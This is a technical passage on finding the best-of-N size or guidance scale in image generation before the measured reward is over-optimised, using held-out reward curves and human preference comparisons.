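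- **A fixed selection strength** stops extra samples from adding pressure. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that plain best-of-N is optimal for win rate if $N$ is well tuned, but can still over-optimise. Its alternative behaves like best-of-N up to about $N=M$, for a chosen $M$, and its performance doesn't fall as $N$ grows further.

### Finding the peak

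For best-of-N, a single pool of base images is enough to estimate the whole curve of held-out reward. Generate $n$ images for a prompt, sort them from lowest to highest measured reward, and let $g_j$ be the held-out score of the $j$-th image. The expected held-out score of the winner among $N$ images drawn from the pool is

$$\hat R(N) = \sum_{j=N}^{n}\frac{\binom{j-1}{N-1}}{\binom{n}{N}}\,g_j.$$

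The fraction is the probability that image $j$ is selected. Gao et al. and Aouad et al. both used this estimator. Averaging the curves over many prompts shows where the held-out score peaks, and the user can stop at that $N$. Weighting the same pool by $e^{\lambda r}$ gives the corresponding curve for exact tilting, as long as $\lambda$ is small enough that a few images don't dominate the weights.

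Reward guidance needs a new batch of images for each guidance scale, but the pool of base images still provides a held-out score for comparison at each level of measured reward. If guided images score clearly lower on the held-out reward than base images with the same measured reward, the sampler is probably the cause, and damping or tempering may help. If the held-out score also falls among the base images with the highest measured reward, the reward itself is the cause, and better sampling won't fix it. This comparison can't separate the two causes when guidance reaches measured rewards that no image in the pool has.

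Held-out rewards are imperfect too. PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward all learned from human choices between generated images, so if one scores an image too highly, the others may as well. They also don't detect a loss of variety. Human ratings avoid these shared scoring errors but take many comparisons when the difference is small. Detecting a true preference rate of 54%, where 50% means no preference, takes about 1,200 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of success at the 5% significance level, while a rate of 60% takes about 200.

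Choosing $N$ or the guidance scale by a held-out score also optimises that score slightly, and the highest score on a noisy curve tends to overestimate the true score at that setting. A careful user would therefore choose the setting on one set of prompts and confirm it on another, preferably with human ratings.
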